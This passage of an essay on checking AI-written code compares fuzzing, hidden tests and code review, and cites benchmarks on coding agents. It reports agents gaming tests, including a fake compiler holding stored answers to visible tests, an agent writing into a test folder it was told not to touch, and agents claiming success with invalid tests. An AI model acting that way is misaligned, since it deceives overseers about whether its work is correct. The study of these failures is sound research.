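| ???? (nothing is certain) | yes | no |
| 0000 (every bit is 0) | no, since 6 AND 2 is 2 | no, because it is wrong |
| ???0 (the last bit is 0) | yes | yes |

The first answer passes the soundness check, and the second scores best on a check that only rewards precision. An agent that has to satisfy both checks is pushed toward the third. The checks didn't limit the length of the routines, and Codex wrote very long ones with many special cases. Regehr notes that a size limit is easy to add.

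A fuzzer that looks only for crashes needs an opposing check too, because a program that rejects every input never crashes. Suppose a fuzzer reports the overflow in `read_name` with a 40-byte name, and an agent adds one line before the copy. Here are four lines it could add:

| New line | Reported input | Further fuzzing | Test that "Ann" still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject names of exactly 40 bytes | passes | fails | passes |
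| Reject names longer than 16 bytes | passes | fails | passes |
| Reject every message | passes | passes | fails |
| Reject names of 16 bytes or more | passes | passes | passes |

The second line is an honest mistake. A 16-byte name fits in the buffer, but the function then writes an end marker one byte past it. About one random message in 65,536 triggers this, so a fuzzer would find it quickly. If the agent only replays the reported input, all four lines look equally good.

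### Why a passing check becomes weaker evidence

Suppose an agent writes 100 changes, of which 30 are faulty, and a check catches 24 of the 30. If the project discards those 24, 6 of the remaining 76 changes (about 8%) are faulty.

Suppose the agent revises the 24 until they pass. If every revision is a real repair, only 6 of the 100 changes are faulty. If half the revisions pass the check without fixing the fault, 18 are faulty. The project is still better off, with 82 sound changes instead of 70, but the share of faulty code among the changes that pass has more than doubled, from 6 of 76 to 18 of 100. Running the same check again would not reveal this, because all 100 changes pass it.

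The value of a clean result therefore depends on how many of the agent's revisions are real repairs. Researchers measure this with held-out tests, which the agent never sees.

### How often agents pass visible tests and fail hidden ones

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked features one at a time, while the held-out tests combined them. For a database, the visible tests might check filtering and grouping separately, and the held-out tests might use both in one query. The written specification required the combinations, so a correct program would pass both sets.

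Every model tested could pass nearly all the visible tests. Claude Code's pass rate was about 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests, whichever of three methods the researchers used to organize its attempts. Gaps were larger for bigger programs. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only a fifth of the variation. Giving the agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap. Stronger models had smaller gaps, and the models tested are several generations old, so current ones probably do better.

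Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which means scoring well on a measure without achieving its purpose. That name implies more intent than their results support. In the most common failure, an agent wrote each feature as a separate piece that could not work with the others. One database built this way passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones. Deliberate exploits were rare. The most extreme was a supposed C compiler that contained stored answers to the visible tests instead of a real compiler. It passed 97% of those tests and none of the held-out ones.

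An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The program that managed the attempts selected the fake over it because the fake's visible score was higher. Selecting code by its test results can therefore favor code that only fits the tests, even if most of an agent's attempts are genuine.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) states that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not enough to prove reward hacking. Its monitor also looks for signs in the code, such as values copied from the visible tests. *EvilGenie* (2025) also counts honest failures separately from reward hacking. On 145 clearly stated problems, three commercial agents produced "legitimate but incorrect" solutions between 21% and 37% of the time. Reward hacking was much more common on ambiguous problems, though there were only nine. It generally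 became rarer as models solved more problems, but *EvilGenie* cannot rule out that it now happens on harder tasks instead.

Some cases are hard to classify. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an agent working on Carbon, a date-handling library, that noticed which settings the visible tests used and added a branch to the program for those settings. The branch may be overfitting, but the tests may also have been the best available description of what users wanted. A reviewer would have to know the intended behavior to decide.

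The two cases need different remedies. Clearer specifications and tests of combined features can help an agent that has misunderstood the task. If an agent has written code specifically to satisfy the tests, the project needs tests the agent has not seen, and its developers should trust the agent's other clean results less.

### Repairs that stop only the reported crash

Security patches are a good test of the loop because each one starts with a visible failure. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 agents 213 vulnerabilities to repair in C and C++ projects, each with one input that crashed the program. After each repair, the researchers replayed that input along with related crashing inputs that fuzzers had found. They also ran the project's unit tests and compared the program's output on harmless inputs with that of a version known to be correct.

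| Agent | Stops the reported crash | Stops related crashes too | Also behaves correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, Team Atlanta's system | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |

Codex stopped the reported crash in 207 of the 213 tasks. In 33 of these, a related input still caused a failure, and in another 48 the program misbehaved on harmless inputs or failed a unit test. About two in five of its apparently successful repairs were faulty. Raising the spending limit by as much as fivefold barely helped.

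These repairs were difficult because Shen and colleagues chose vulnerabilities whose cause lay outside the functions running at the time of the crash. They also moved the flaws into newer versions of the projects and altered the surrounding code, because about 25% of agents' patches on an older benchmark closely resembled the developers' published fixes.

A flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, shows how a bad repair can also make a bug harder to find. Mruby's compiler passed long lists of arguments in the wrong form, but the program crashed only later, when it read them. An agent added a check where the crash occurred. Similar calls elsewhere still read out of bounds, and some inputs that passed the new check silently gave wrong answers. The patch had turned part of a memory error that sanitizers detect into a logic flaw they miss.

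### 1Password's FLAWED study

The password-manager company 1Password got even lower success rates. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six recent vulnerabilities whose fixes required changes in several places. The vulnerabilities were in widely used software, including Chrome and the Linux kernel. Each model worked in three modes: writing a patch in one attempt, revising it with the help of a validator, and exploring freely. Agents could also receive scripts that reproduced the vulnerability, which they could use to check their own work.

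The models made 6,480 attempts. The researchers excluded 400 in which a model appeared to have looked for the published fix. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the rest, averaged over all three modes:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability cleanly | 26.0% |
| Fixed it but wrongly changed other behavior | 20.1% |
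| Left it open, added a new vulnerability, or both | 53.9% |

More than a third of the patches that fixed the vulnerability were fragile. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, a component could run user input as code. Both models often escaped certain characters, which marks them as plain text, instead of replacing the component with a restricted one. This can block the known attack, but a different input could still exploit the component.

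Clean fixes rose to 31% when the prompt included correct guidance and fell to 15% when it included wrong information about the cause or the fix. According to a Japanese summary of the revised paper, 山下 (2026), *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証*, agents sometimes followed a wrong suggestion even after their own tools had returned evidence against it. They also tended to block only the route the reproduction script used and miss a neighboring one with the same flaw.

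The 26% figure is weak evidence of how agents perform under good conditions. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* describes a review by the security firm Trail of Bits, which pointed out that some prompts demanded the wrong fix or prohibited testing. Trail of Bits found that 86% of the 3,067 patches it counted blocked the supplied attack, but acknowledges that this greatly overstates the share of full repairs. The two figures cover different sets of patches, so the gap between them does not directly measure overfitting.

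The grading was also unreliable, because the two models graded the patches. flyingpenguin's hostile critique, *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, quotes the paper's own figures: the automatic grades matched human review only 65.9% of the time. For the Linux vulnerability, 248 patches contained a known bug, and the graders caught it in 24. The official fix they used as a reference had contained the same bug until the kernel's maintainers corrected it. As in differential testing, the graders mostly missed an error that the reference had shared.

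### How compilers become resistant to a fuzzer

Code can overfit to a check even when nobody is trying to game it. For years, compiler developers fixed the bugs that the fuzzer Csmith found. In 2019, Regehr ran a million Csmith tests on LLVM overnight without a crash or miscompilation. In *CSMITHEDGE*, Even-Mendoza, Cadar and Donaldson describe such compilers as "immune" to Csmith. Csmith's programs trigger the remaining bugs very rarely or not at all.

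By the rule of three, a million clean tests put LLVM's failure rate below three in a million Csmith programs. Yet the newer YARPGen found many bugs in major compilers that Csmith could not, because it generated different kinds of programs that exercised the compilers in different ways. LLVM has since reportedly become resistant to YARPGen too.

Csmith's limits come partly from the safety checks it adds to risky arithmetic, such as one that returns the first number instead of dividing by zero. Some compiler optimizations apply only to plain arithmetic, so Csmith's programs may never trigger them. Even-Mendoza and colleagues built CsmithEdge, which relaxes some of Csmith's restrictions, removes unnecessary safety checks and uses sanitizers and other tools to filter out invalid programs. CsmithEdge found seven new miscompilation bugs in GCC, LLVM and Microsoft's compiler that intensive testing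 with Csmith had missed. In its default setup, it produced usable tests at a little under two-thirds of Csmith's rate.

With a coding agent, this process could take days instead of years. An agent that fixes every failure one fuzzer finds will eventually get clean runs, even if the code still has bugs that the fuzzer can't reach.

### Keeping some checks out of the loop

The easiest remedy is to run the final test with a fresh random seed, the number that determines which inputs a generator produces. This exposes code that contains answers to particular inputs, such as the fake C compiler. It would not have helped with LLVM, because a new seed produces different programs of the same kind.

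A held-out generator covers more, because the agent develops against one fuzzer and the project judges the result with another. Regehr did this by running Csmith on a compiler that Codex had repaired using YARPGen. For security patches, the project can fuzz the unpatched version starting from the reported crash, then replay any related crashes on the patched version. In *PatchBench*, ten minutes of this fuzzing found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per vulnerability, compared with four from an ordinary fuzzer. Random testing of any kind still gives only weak assurance against a deliberately hidden flaw.

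Once the agent receives a failing input from the second, held-out fuzzer, that fuzzer becomes part of the feedback loop, and its later clean runs are weaker evidence that the code is correct. A project can delay this by saving the second fuzzer for final checks and changing it from time to time. Writing a new compiler fuzzer takes a lot of work, but CsmithEdge shows that modifying an existing one can be enough.

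Projects should also prevent agents from editing the checks that decide whether to accept a change. An instruction may not be enough. *The Verification Horizon* describes an agent that acknowledged a rule against writing in the test folder and then created a file there anyway. It is safer to run the final checks on a separate machine, using the project's own copies of the tests, harnesses and build settings. Agents can still propose new harnesses, as long as somebody else approves them. These measures prevent tampering but not overfitting, since an agent can fit its code to a test without changing the test.

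Separately written properties help catch wrong behavior that no crash reveals. In Codex's *PatchBench* results, the behavior checks exposed more faulty repairs than the additional crashing inputs did. Ideally, somebody writes the properties from the specification before seeing the code, so that the properties don't repeat the code's mistakes.

Showing the agent more tests is a less reliable remedy. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests of combined features, the gap for the database task shrank from 35 points to 9, but the one for the C compiler grew by 25 points. They suggest that extra tests help when an agent can do the task but lacks feedback, and can backfire when the task is too hard for it.

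Defining good properties takes human time. Shen and colleagues had to prepare a correct repair by hand for each of their 213 tasks before they could compare behavior. A project fixing a new bug has no such reference yet, so somebody has to decide which behavior should stay the same.

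## Fuzzing compared with human and AI code review

A project that replaces human review with fuzzing loses whatever its reviewers would have found. Controlled experiments suggest that reviewers often find surprisingly few security flaws unless they are told what to look for.

### What human reviewers find

In *Less is More* (2022), about 150 developers reviewed a code change containing two planted vulnerabilities. About 33 of them got no special instructions, and of these, 3% (apparently one person) found the first vulnerability and 21% found the second. The researchers told the other 117 to focus on security, and about 46% of them found the first and about 62% found the second. The group without instructions was small, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. Telling reviewers to think about security takes almost no effort, so any project that relies on human review should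 do it.

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) tested whether reviewers notice when a program fails to check its input properly, a mistake similar to the one in `read_name`. The researchers told reviewers who missed it that the change contained a vulnerability and let them try again. Many then found it, according to *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022). Some participants said they never consider vulnerabilities when reviewing code. Lack of attention therefore seems to cause many of the misses, at least on small changes. The researchers warn that results might differ for larger changes, which put more load on a reviewer.

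LeadDev cites 2008 research by Capers Jones on bugs in general, in which formal inspections found 60–65% of latent defects and most forms of testing found around 30%. These numbers are more favorable to human reviewers, but formal inspections are slow and structured, and few teams would apply them to every change an agent makes. The research also predates coverage-guided fuzzers such as AFL.

All of this evidence predates coding agents. Reviewers may do worse on agents' code, and not only because it looks plausible. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* cites research in which students greatly overestimated how well they could explain everyday devices. Reviewers can overestimate their understanding of a program in the same way. People who trust an automated system also accept wrong suggestions, such as a duplicated routine, and overlook what the system left out, such as an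 error handler. A fuzzer can often expose a missing error handler, but it won't report a duplicated routine that works correctly. These arguments come from general psychology, so we can't use them to estimate how many more bugs reviewers miss when an agent wrote the code.

### Fuzzilli and BigSleep on V8

AI reviewers can read every code change, which people increasingly cannot. The best direct comparison of AI review with fuzzing is *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026), from Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. It compares two tools that Google runs on V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs. BigSleep is an AI agent that reads new changes once a day and writes a test case for any bug it finds. The comparison starts in April 2026, when BigSleep began running automatically, and ends in September.

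| | Fuzzilli | BigSleep |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Actionable vulnerabilities | 37 | 45 |

The method with the most bugs changes twice as the filters get stricter. BigSleep's total includes many configuration and integration problems. For example, a mechanism for blocking unsafe settings did not work properly yet. These bugs were real but had little effect on security, so Groß removed everything that the bug tracker did not class as a vulnerability.

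That put Fuzzilli far ahead, but many of its reports were duplicates or needed no action. In one case, ClusterFuzz filed a Fuzzilli bug on May 11 and closed it later that day, before any developer had worked on it. Most likely, a developer had fixed the same bug under another report. ClusterFuzz had not matched the two reports because the crashes left slightly different stack traces, the lists of functions running at the time. Groß therefore counted a vulnerability as actionable only if at least one fix referred to it and nobody had marked it as a duplicate or intended behavior. About 21% of Fuzzilli's vulnerability reports and 47% of BigSleep's met this standard.

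Only 25% of the specific bugs that the tools reported overlapped. Groß notes that this method tends to underestimate the overlap. One likely reason is that Fuzzilli usually picks up a change within a few hours, so developers may have fixed a bug before BigSleep's daily run. Project Zero also ran experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 to test how many both tools could find, and the overlap was roughly 60%.

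The difference matters for anyone who wants to run only one tool. Suppose that both percentages are shares of all distinct vulnerabilities, and apply them to the 82 actionable ones in the table:

| | 25% overlap | 60% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct vulnerabilities | 66 | 51 |
| Found only by Fuzzilli | 21 | 6 |
| Found only by BigSleep | 29 | 14 |

Without Fuzzilli, Google would have missed about a third of the vulnerabilities in one case and an eighth in the other. Groß recommends using both methods.

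Groß could not work out whether ClusterFuzz or BigSleep costs less per bug. Google has put some effort into making ClusterFuzz efficient but has not done so for BigSleep, and it has tuned neither for the lowest cost per bug. A cost comparison today would mostly reflect how much work has gone into each system's efficiency.

The near tie may not apply to other software. V8 has a mature testing setup, and Fuzzilli is built specifically for JavaScript engines. Most projects have much weaker fuzzing, as GitHub's audits showed, so an AI reviewer would probably have a larger lead there. Both tools send their findings through ClusterFuzz, which sorts crashes, so the comparison provides little evidence about flaws that never cause a crash.

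### Bugs that break a rule without crashing

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) looks at those flaws. The researchers collected 21 logic bugs that had become public between 2016 and 2026, mostly in the database SQLite and the image library image-png. They gave Claude Mythos 5 the faulty source code and tried four methods. A bug counted as found if the model submitted an input that produced different results in the faulty and repaired versions. In half the trials, the researchers also told the model which rule the code was supposed to follow. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, gives the results:

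| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution directed by a model | 0 | 13 by reading the code, 2 of them confirmed by the engine |

When given only the code, AI review did best because a model can infer what a function is for and look for inputs that defeat that purpose. A fuzzer without the rule has no oracle for these bugs. Giving the AI reviewer the rule nearly doubled the number of bugs it found, much as a simple instruction helped the human reviewers. Writing down requirements is therefore worthwhile even if only an AI reviewer reads them.

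The benchmark has two weaknesses. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, and the score counts only bugs found, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms a developer would have to read. The models may also have seen some of these bugs in training, but Anthropic's researchers found previously undisclosed bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler and part of the Linux kernel, which the models couldn't have memorized. AI review is improving quickly. From the code alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

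Reading code also helps find bugs that occur only in rare states. A model can reason that a counter will eventually equal a marker value, as in the FFmpeg flaw, without building up the count one input at a time.

### Confirming an AI reviewer's report with a test

Fuzzers provide better evidence than reviewers do, because anyone can replay a failure, and the result doesn't depend on whether a model finds the code convincing. This is important when the model reviewing the code also wrote it, since it may repeat an earlier misjudgment.

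A reviewer's report can be turned into the same kind of evidence. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ANYPoC*, describe a system in which agents try to write a proof of concept, a test that triggers the reported bug. Suppose an AI reviewer reports that the shop's invoice function lets customers read each other's invoices. ANYPoC would handle the report in three steps:

1. An analyzer reads the code to see whether the report is factually right, for example whether the function really lacks an ownership check.
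2. A generator writes a test that creates an invoice as customer A and requests it as customer B. It runs the test and saves the output.
3. A checker works out what result would demonstrate the bug, then runs the test again in a fresh environment. It can't see the generator's reasoning, and it rejects tests that need an unrealistic setup, such as giving B an administrator's password.

The last step is there because agents often claim success without achieving it. The researchers gave two ordinary coding agents 96 reports of real bugs and 96 false reports, with the option of answering that no test was possible. They then ran ANYPoC on the same reports with the same models:

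| | Claude Code alone | ANYPoC with Claude Code | Codex alone | ANYPoC with Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real bugs with a valid test | 43 | 62 | 47 | 61 |
| False reports rejected | 4 | 82 | 14 | 92 |
| Valid share of all tests produced | 23% | 76% | 28% | 91% |
| Average cost per report | $2.42 | $5.02 | $1.26 | $2.61 |

On their own, the agents produced a supposed test for 85% to 96% of the false reports. Some invalid tests were separate programs that imitated the software without running it. Nearly three in four of Codex's tests were invalid, compared with about one in eleven of ANYPoC's.

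The comparison somewhat favors ANYPoC, because it had already rejected half of the false reports during earlier use. But it also rejected 40 and 47 of the other 48, which came from the projects' own bug trackers, so the result holds up. ANYPoC's main benefit is filtering out false reports. On real bugs from the same trackers, it produced valid tests with Codex for 26 of 48, hardly more than the 24 that Codex managed alone.

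A rejection is also weaker evidence than a working test. ANYPoC discarded about 30% of the real bugs. On average, 72% of its correct rejections came from the analyzer, before anything had run, so they were based on a model's judgment.

Even so, the system saved a great deal of work at full scale. A simple AI reviewer produced about 2,700 reports on 12 large programs, including Firefox, OpenSSL and FFmpeg, and most were wrong or duplicates. Three of the researchers used ANYPoC to narrow them down to 121 new bugs. Developers have confirmed 108, fixed 92 and added 46 of the tests to their official test suites. One bug made Firefox's JavaScript engine fall back to a slow path when it converted certain text to a number, and in the test the operation took 165 milliseconds instead of 5. Few fuzzers would have treated this as a failure, because the results were correct and nothing crashed.

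A working test still doesn't prove that the behavior is wrong. Developers classed two of ANYPoC's other reports as intended behavior and revised their documentation to make this clear.

### Triage, severity and repair

AI code review has produced many reports that nobody has checked. Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview on 281 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. By May 22, 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed that 90.8% were real. Only 97 fixes had reached the projects. Reviewing the other 21,119 at half an hour each would take one person about six years of full-time work. The share that are real is probably different in this group, because the 1,900 were unlikely to be a random sample.

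The model was much worse at rating severity. Of the 27 findings that had received an official vulnerability number, it rated 13 too high and one too low. Only one of its eight "critical" ratings held up. For example, it rated a flaw in Temporal, a system for running long business processes, as critical, but the maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10. An attacker would already need a privileged internal credential to exploit it. A model given only the source code often can't determine who holds such credentials or how people deploy the software. A team that worked through the reports in order of the model's severity ratings would therefore have started with some flaws that were less serious than rated.

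Even when every bug report is correct, someone still has to fix the bugs. In October 2026, the maintainer of radare2, a program for analyzing software, signed up for a free Anthropic scanning service. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes the resulting email, which contained 372 reports, each with a reproducing input and an AddressSanitizer log. The maintainer found no false positives. Years of fuzzing and static analysis had missed these bugs, which is further evidence that AI review adds a lot. But one person maintains radare2 as a hobby, and the project's policy is to fix and disclose known vulnerabilities within 24 hours. At one hour per bug, the repairs would take more than nine 40-hour weeks.

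Large companies have the same problem. *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reports that Claude found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in Microsoft's SharePoint in April. A manager told engineers that Claude was finding bugs faster than they could fix them. Agents can write the patches, but security patches often need a skilled reviewer too. Mierczuk and colleagues concluded that this reviewer should know the codebase well. SRLabs points out that counting reports is a poor way to measure progress if the fixes are never released.

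### Working changes that maintainers would reject

Maintainers also turn down changes that contain no bugs. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built the FrontierCode benchmark to measure whether maintainers would accept an agent's work. More than 20 experienced open-source developers wrote tasks and grading criteria for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, give an example from a C++ project in which the task was to send every warning through a new logging function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error output. Users see the same text either way, but if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first lines will go to the new destination. The maintainer considered this a reason to reject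 the change. No fuzzer or differential test could detect this problem, because the program's present behavior is correct.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has harder tasks and more requirements that agents have to work out themselves. For example, a request may describe a bug in one part of a program when a similar part has the same bug, and a thorough agent should fix both. A change scores zero if it fails any requirement that a maintainer would insist on, and otherwise earns points for quality. The best model at launch in October, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, and Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Because an acceptable change can score below 100%, the share of Opus 5.5's changes that were acceptable is probably higher than 45.5%. Still, the best agents fall short of maintainers' standards on many of these tasks.

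Some of the standards are easy to automate. A script can limit how many files a change touches, or check that an agent's new tests fail on the old code, which shows that the tests check something. For readability and design, FrontierCode has a language model grade the change against criteria the maintainer wrote. A project could use the same method on its own changes, though someone would have to write and update the criteria.

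Human approval is not a perfect standard either. In 80% of tasks, FrontierCode's reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged. Audits of these solutions often found subtle edge cases, and in one project an agent found a security vulnerability in the merged code.

### The case for shipping code that nobody has read

Conffab's *Toward automated verification of unreviewed AI-generated code* (2026) quotes a March 2026 post by the programmer Peter Lavigne, who ran an experiment to see what using unread code in production would require. Lavigne no longer thinks AI-generated code always needs review, meaning a line-by-line reading, but still thinks it always needs verification. Verification can consist of review, machine-enforced constraints, or both. According to the summary *Verify AI Code Without Reading It* (2026), Lavigne's constraints included property-based tests,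 a ban on side effects, and mutation testing, which checks the tests with planted bugs, as Hassnain did. Code that passes can be treated like a compiler's output, which programmers rarely read.

Lavigne's example was FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise that replaces multiples of three and five with words. One reader in the Hacker News thread *Toward automated verification of unreviewed AI-generated code* objected that FizzBuzz has almost no complexity and is unusually easy to verify. In a larger program, the harder questions are whether the code is fast enough and whether developers can keep extending it.

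*Software 2.0* gives a more convincing example, ShellSyntaxTree, which is a parser for bash and PowerShell commands. An AI assistant called Netclaw uses it to decide which commands can run without asking a person, so a parsing mistake could let through a command the user never approved. Netclaw has thousands of active installations. The parser's developer rarely reads the code and once left Codex working on it for two and a half days.

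The developer writes specifications and collects examples instead of reading the code. After every change, the parser runs on thousands of commands with known correct results, which takes less than a minute. Any mistake found in Netclaw becomes a new test. If a command is too complicated to analyze, the parser reports this instead of guessing. The developer doesn't know either command language well enough to model it fully, and estimates that reading the code would add "approximately zero value".

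The argument is strong for a program like this because human reviewers miss many flaws even in short changes and can't reread the whole program whenever an agent edits it. A large test collection can check every version, and its coverage improves with each mistake that someone reports. But most of the bash examples came from commands that AI agents had run. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean results from a random sample of such commands would bound their failure rate at 0.1%, though they wouldn't bound the rate for commands that an attacker designed to confuse the parser. A held-out fuzzer would therefore be a useful addition.

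The developer recommends reading most AI-written code. ShellSyntaxTree has a narrow purpose, is easy to verify and produces quick feedback from real use, but applications that handle user data, secrets and connections to other systems are much harder to verify.

StrongDM, a security infrastructure company, goes further and bars people from writing or reviewing code (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). People provide specifications and scenarios, and agents work until the software satisfies them. Willison (2026) calls this the "Dark Factory" level of AI adoption, after the manufacturing term for plants where robots work without lights.

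The best objection to relying on tests alone is that specifications and scenarios cover only what somebody thought to include. If nobody asks for an ownership check, it will be missing from the code, the specification and the tests, so the code will still pass every test. A human reviewer who knows the business might notice the gap, but the experiments on human review suggest that many would not. Anthropic's results on logic bugs indicate that an AI reviewer might do better. There is therefore a good case for replacing line-by-line reading with AI review in many projects, but a weaker one for relying on tests alone.

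A separate objection concerns responsibility. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that development without review upends how we assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulations are not ready for it. *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* (2026) would require a person to answer for every change and a human to do a threat review of code that handles logins, payments, secrets or untrusted input. The person who answers for a change needs some basis for approving its release, though that could be test results and a short list of accepted risks.

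A team also learns how its system works by reading the code. If nobody understands a program, the engineer on call will struggle to repair it. An agent may be able to explain and fix the code on demand, but then the team depends on the agent most when something has gone wrong. Teams may not have time to understand the code, however. The maintainers of the programming language OCaml rejected a 13,000-line AI-generated change because nobody had time to review it, even though the code was not necessarily bad.
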